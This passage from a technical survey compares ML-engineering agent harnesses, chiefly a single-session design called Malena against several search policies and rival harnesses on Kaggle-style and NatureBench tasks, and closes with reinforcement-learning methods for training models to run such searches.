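To compare search policies, Brilliantov and colleagues ran Oneshot sessions one after another for 24 hours. Under three of the four policies, a new session starts from an earlier session's script and written explanation, and the agent decides whether to refine that design or abandon it. Chain starts from the latest solution, and Greedy starts from the one with the best validation score. Best-of-N starts every session from scratch and submits the solution with the best validation score.

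The remaining policy, UCB1, resembles the UCT rule but compares all the solutions in the tree at once instead of walking down from the root. It picks the solution $n$ with the highest value of

$$R(n) = \frac{\sigma(\hat{s}(n))}{|V|-1} + 0.75\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|V|+1)}{|C(n)|+1}}$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of solutions so far, $|C(n)|$ is the number made directly from $n$, and $\hat{s}(n)$ is the best validation score among $n$ and its descendants. The function $\sigma$ turns that score into a rank, from 0 for the worst to $|V|-1$ for the best. Suppose there are five solutions. The best has one child, so its total is 1 + 0.71 = 1.71. The second-best, in another branch, has no children, so its total is 0.75 + 1.00 = 1.75, and the next session starts there.

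| Method | Percentile rank, chosen by validation score | Percentile rank, oracle selection | Loss from selection | Malena's lead in medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 | 11.9 points |
| Chain | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 | 7.7 points |
| Greedy | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 | 6.6 points |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 | 6.6 points |
| Malena | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 | |

No search policy was significantly better than another. The widest gap, between UCB1 and Best-of-N, was 2.7 percentile points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 6.6. This agrees with what Toledo and colleagues found for agents that write each script in one reply. But the interval is wide enough to include a useful gain. A 24-hour run also has room for only a few sessions of up to six hours each, so a search policy has few choices in which to gain an advantage.

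### One session for the whole day

Malena replaces the chain with a single session. The agent may build any number of pipelines, and if it stops early, the harness sends it a short message with the time remaining. The agent has tools for registering a submission with its validation score, checking the hardware and remaining time, and running jobs in the background. The submission with the best validation score is used as the final one.

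Malena won medals in 59.4% of runs on the 29 competitions. Its lead in medal rate over each of the four policies is statistically significant, though the confidence intervals for three of these leads start at 1.1 points or less. In percentile rank, only its leads over Best-of-N and Chain are significant. The intervals come from resampling runs on a fixed set of competitions, so they don't reflect how much the results would vary on other tasks.

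Malena's advantage over Best-of-N comes almost entirely from choosing the right submission. The two methods' best submissions had nearly equal percentile ranks, 71.0 and 71.2, but Best-of-N lost 6.8 points by picking the wrong one. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that a single session's scores are comparable because it reuses its validation code and data split, while independent sessions each design their own.

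In 12-hour Best-of-N runs, starting every session from the same baseline with a shared validation scheme cut the selection loss from 5.4 to 2.0 points. It also made the best submissions worse, so the final percentile rank was 61.2, versus 62.6 without the change. A hidden validation set like AIRA2's gave 61.6, but it took away training data. These differences in rank are within the noise.

### How the agent searches

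AIDE and MLEvolve store separate scripts in a tree, while Malena usually builds one general pipeline and keeps improving its parts. In one run, GLM 5.2 had to identify individual whales from photographs of their tails, and the run produced 80 snapshots of the code. By the 17th, the agent had settled on a network that turns each photograph into a vector, followed by a search for the most similar known whales. A small classifier flagged whales that were not in the training data. In the remaining 63 snapshots, the agent changed parts of this pipeline, such as the network, the image resolution or the threshold for flagging a new whale.

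The agent also diagnosed its errors. When its score was 0.663, it had worked out that detecting new whales better could raise the score to 0.722, but it decided to improve the network first. A greedy harness would have compared only the scores. Malena can also reuse trained networks and data-loading code from one attempt to the next.

To compare what the methods tried, the team used GLM 5.2 to label the techniques in snapshots from ten competitions. Malena started with techniques from all stages of the pipeline and moved towards combining models and adjusting their predictions near the end. MLEvolve's mix hardly changed after the first tenth of a run. In a competition on eye disease, Malena used an ensemble's predictions on the test images as extra training labels, both with GLM 5.2 and with Kimi K3. None of the compared runs with AiScientist (described below), MLEvolve or Oneshot did this.

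The logs are good evidence that a strong model can vary its approach and return to earlier work without instructions from a harness. They do not show that variety leads to more medals, since Malena and MLEvolve used the rarest techniques of the methods compared, yet MLEvolve won far fewer medals with GLM 5.2.

### Extra agents, reminders and advice

Brilliantov and colleagues then added ways for several agents to work together. They used 14 competitions, leaving out those that Gemma 4 could already solve and those that Kimi K3 could not.

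| Version of Malena | Medal rate, 14 competitions |
|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% |
| One agent, encouraged to delegate to sub-agents | 45.2% |
| Three independent agents on the same GPU | 52.4% |
| Three agents on the same GPU that can send messages to each other | 33.3% |

Only the 22-point loss with messages is statistically significant. The three independent agents found slightly better solutions than one agent, with an oracle percentile rank of 71.8 against 69.3. Choosing the final solution by validation score removed about half of that gain, leaving the percentile ranks at 67.8 and 66.5.

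A strong model can evidently work with a small harness, but some minor changes to the harness mattered more than the search policy. On the 29 competitions, removing the tools for background jobs had no clear effect, but also removing the tool that reports hardware and remaining time lowered the medal rate from 59.4% to 50.6%. Adding four automatic messages about elapsed time lowered it to 48.9%. Both drops are significant.

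The study also gives some evidence on retrieval. The researchers gave Malena eight written guides to machine-learning strategy, such as how to build a quick baseline or when to abandon an approach. In 12-hour runs on the 14 competitions, the medal rate was 38.1% with the guides and 40.3% without them. General advice may add little to what GLM 5.2 learned in training. The guides contained no solved cases, so this result doesn't show whether a case bank like DS-Agent's would help. A tool for finding pretrained models online raised the percentile rank of single Oneshot sessions from 55.2 to 57.1, a barely significant gain.

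Long sessions can also exceed the model's context window. The team cut GLM 5.2's window from a million tokens to 64,000, which forced the software to summarise the session an average of 9.5 times per run. On ten hard competitions, the medal rate fell from 57.5% to 50.0%, a difference well within the noise.

### Against four other harnesses

The team compared Malena with four published harnesses, using the same backbone models, GPU and 24-hour limit. MLEvolve links the branches of a search tree, and ScienceFlow controls which training jobs may run. Arbor uses one agent to maintain a tree of ideas and others to test them. AiScientist, which is not the AI Scientist from the FML-bench comparison, runs as one long conversation, can start sub-agents, and keeps logs of its code and experiments.

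| Backbone model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | Not run |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | Not run | 20.0% | 22.2% | Not run |

Malena's clearest win is with GLM 5.2, where it leads AiScientist, the best of the others, by 15.4 points (interval 8.7 to 21.9). The team also ran most of its experiments with Malena's design on this model. With Kimi K3, Malena and Arbor have the same medal rate, but Malena's percentile rank is significantly higher. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor leads by 5.6 points, which could be chance.

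MLEvolve does best against Malena with the weakest model, Gemma 4. Its lead in medals is not significant, but its percentile rank is 42.9 against Malena's 32.4, a gap well outside the noise. A fixed sequence of drafting, debugging and improving seems to help a model that is less able to organise its own work. Gemma 4 also has a shorter context window than GLM 5.2, so a day-long session requires more summarising.

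With stronger models, MLEvolve trails Malena partly because it is worse at choosing its final submission. With Kimi K3, MLEvolve produced a medal-winning submission in 63.3% of runs but chose one in only 50.0%. Malena produced one in 65.6% and chose one in 60.0%. The search tree was therefore almost as good at finding medal-winning solutions, and a better rule for choosing among them could recover many of the medals MLEvolve lost at the final choice.

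### NatureBench and the cost of a run

Because Kaggle solutions are public, Brilliantov and colleagues also used 40 tasks from NatureBench, which asks agents to beat results published in recent papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Each run lasted eight hours.

| Backbone model | Malena | AiScientist | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 21.7% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 26.7% | 27.1% | 11.7% |

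The percentages are the shares of runs that beat the published result. Malena and AiScientist are too close to rank, and both beat it roughly twice as often as MLEvolve did. NatureBench lets agents request a test score as often as they like and counts the best one, so each extra request is another chance to beat the published result. MLEvolve requested a median of eight scores per run, compared with 16 for Malena and 18 for AiScientist, which puts MLEvolve at a disadvantage.

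With GLM 5.2, a Malena run on MLE-bench cost $12.12 in LLM fees, about six times AiScientist's $1.95. Malena sends its whole conversation back to the model at every step, while AiScientist starts shorter conversations as it goes. The team assumed that providers charge a tenth of the normal input price for text they have already processed. Renting the GPU for the day costs more than either system's LLM fees. With Kimi K3, whose output is more expensive, MLEvolve had the highest LLM fees.

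### Limits of the comparison

The team could run each competition only three or four times, for 24 hours each. It considers the evidence strong enough to say that, with strong models, Malena is no worse than the others, but not to say how much better it is.

Uneven tuning is a more serious concern, because the team built Malena and had to adapt the rival agents to new models. It fixed faults that stopped MLEvolve and ScienceFlow from working with GLM 5.2, and tried other settings for both and for Arbor. On ten competitions with DeepSeek V4 Flash, lowering MLEvolve's reasoning effort from maximum to medium more than tripled the number of scripts per run, from 18.5 to 62.8, and raised the medal rate from 0% to 25%. The team used medium effort for that model but ran MLEvolve at maximum effort with the others. It reports no such test with GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3, where a lower setting might also have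 allowed more search.

ScienceFlow's 34.4% with DeepSeek V4 Flash is also surprisingly low, less than half the rate its developers reported with a preview of that model. The different tasks and the repaired leaks explain some of the gap, but the gap is large enough to suggest that ScienceFlow performed below its best.

The check for memorised solutions was more reassuring. The team compared Malena's code with 1,350 public solutions and flagged none of the 924,750 pairs as copied. Like OpenAI's own checks, this one would miss an idea that the model remembered but wrote in different code.

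### Why AIRA2 points the other way

The Malena and AIRA2 studies both found that it helps to build on earlier work. Malena, which keeps that work in its session and files, beat Best-of-N by 5.1 points. In AIRA2, which keeps it in a shared population, evolution on eight GPUs beat independent attempts by 10.8 percentile points after 72 hours. Those independent agents started afresh after each submission, so they correspond to Best-of-N. AIRA2's result therefore doesn't contradict Malena's success without a population.

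The results still conflict on search policies, since Brilliantov and colleagues found no significant gain from chaining sessions. Compute could explain this, because AIRA2 used 576 GPU-hours (eight GPUs for 72 hours) and each run in the Malena study used 24. After three hours, when AIRA2 had also used 24 GPU-hours, evolution led the independent agents by 5.2 points, only about one standard error if the errors of the two versions are independent. The lead grew later because the independent agents stopped improving. In the Malena study, best-of-N also started strongly and then slowed down, so its disadvantage might have grown with more time.

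The quality of the scores may also matter. AIRA2's evolution used one fixed, hidden score, while the chained sessions relied on scores the agents calculated themselves. The Malena study tested hidden scores only in independent sessions, so it can't show whether they would have helped Greedy or UCB1.

Each of AIRA2's eight parallel workers had its own GPU and received earlier candidates from the harness, whereas Malena's three agents competed for one GPU and exchanged free-form messages. AIRA2's backbone model was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, while most of the Malena tests used GLM 5.2.

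After 24 hours, Malena with GLM 5.2 on one A100 had a percentile rank of 69.7 and a medal rate of 62.5%. AIRA2 had a percentile rank of 71.8 and a medal rate of 57.8% on eight faster H200s, and 56.8 and 41.1% on one. The two task sets are the same apart from one replacement and the repairs. The comparison is not controlled, but it suggests that a single long session is the better use of one GPU. Neither team ran several Malena-style sessions on separate GPUs with a shared population, which would test whether evolution still helps agents that already remember their own work.

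### Training the model on the search itself

If a model can learn to manage its own search, training could replace part of the harness. Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt tasks and then makes its better-scoring actions more likely. This is slow for pipelines because each attempt may involve training another model. *AceGRPO* (Cai, Liu et al., 2026) therefore trains on single steps of the search. In each step, the model receives a task, the current script and the history of attempts, and has to draft, debug or improve a script. Each result becomes a possible starting point for a later step.

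The model writes eight scripts from each starting point and learns from the differences between their rewards. If all eight fail, or all do equally well, there is nothing to learn. AceGRPO therefore favours starting points with a high value of

$$P(x) = \mathrm{clip}(\sigma, 0, \delta_{max}) \cdot \mathrm{clip}(1-\mu, 0, 1)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards from the last time the model worked on $x$, and $\delta_{max}$ caps the effect of extreme variation. Suppose four scripts fail with a reward of 0 and four earn 0.8. Then $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.4 and the value is 0.24, unless the cap lowers it. Eight failures give a value of 0.

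Cai and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 134 competitions that do not overlap with MLE-bench. On the Lite set, with 12 hours per run, training raised its medal rate from 27.3% to 51.5%. The trained model's first valid submission won a medal in 27.3% of runs, the same rate the untrained model reached after the full 12 hours. The trained model therefore wrote better first drafts and then improved on them. Training only on examples of successful steps, without reinforcement learning, raised the rate to 36.4%. Results varied considerably across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points for the trained model.

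Training on whole runs becomes practical if the tasks are tiny. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to turn 60 competitions into 848 artificial ones, each with 50 to 200 training samples. The average time to run a script fell from 196 seconds to 14. The model earned part of its reward for producing a valid file and more for passing thresholds modelled on Kaggle medals.

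| Qwen3 model | Medals before training (of 22) | Medals after training (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 3 | 5 |
| 14 billion parameters | 4 | 5 |
| 30 billion parameters | 3 | 6 |

The percentages in the paper correspond to these whole numbers of medals, which is consistent with one run per competition. Zhou and colleagues report relative improvements of up to about 100%, which amount to one to three medals. The skills carried over partly to harnesses not used in training. With AIRA-dojo's harness, the 14-billion model went from two medals to five, while with AIDE's the 30-billion model stayed at three. Skills learned by imitating runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried over badly. On another set of 62 competitions, imitation lowered the 30-billion model's share of valid submissions from 71.0% to 17.7% in one harness, while reinforcement learning raised it to 83.9%.

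*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), from the Agents-A1 Team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a 35-billion-parameter model trained partly on records of tree searches. The harness grows a tree of scripts like MLEvolve's, but the model moves through it with tools. One tool starts a new branch, another edits a script to create a child, and others list the scripts by score, reopen an old one or exclude one whose score looks unreliable. The model therefore chooses the next script itself, whereas AIDE uses a fixed rule. For the training data, the team collected runs from teacher models, kept those with valid and competitive submissions, and cut out stretches where the work had gone backwards.
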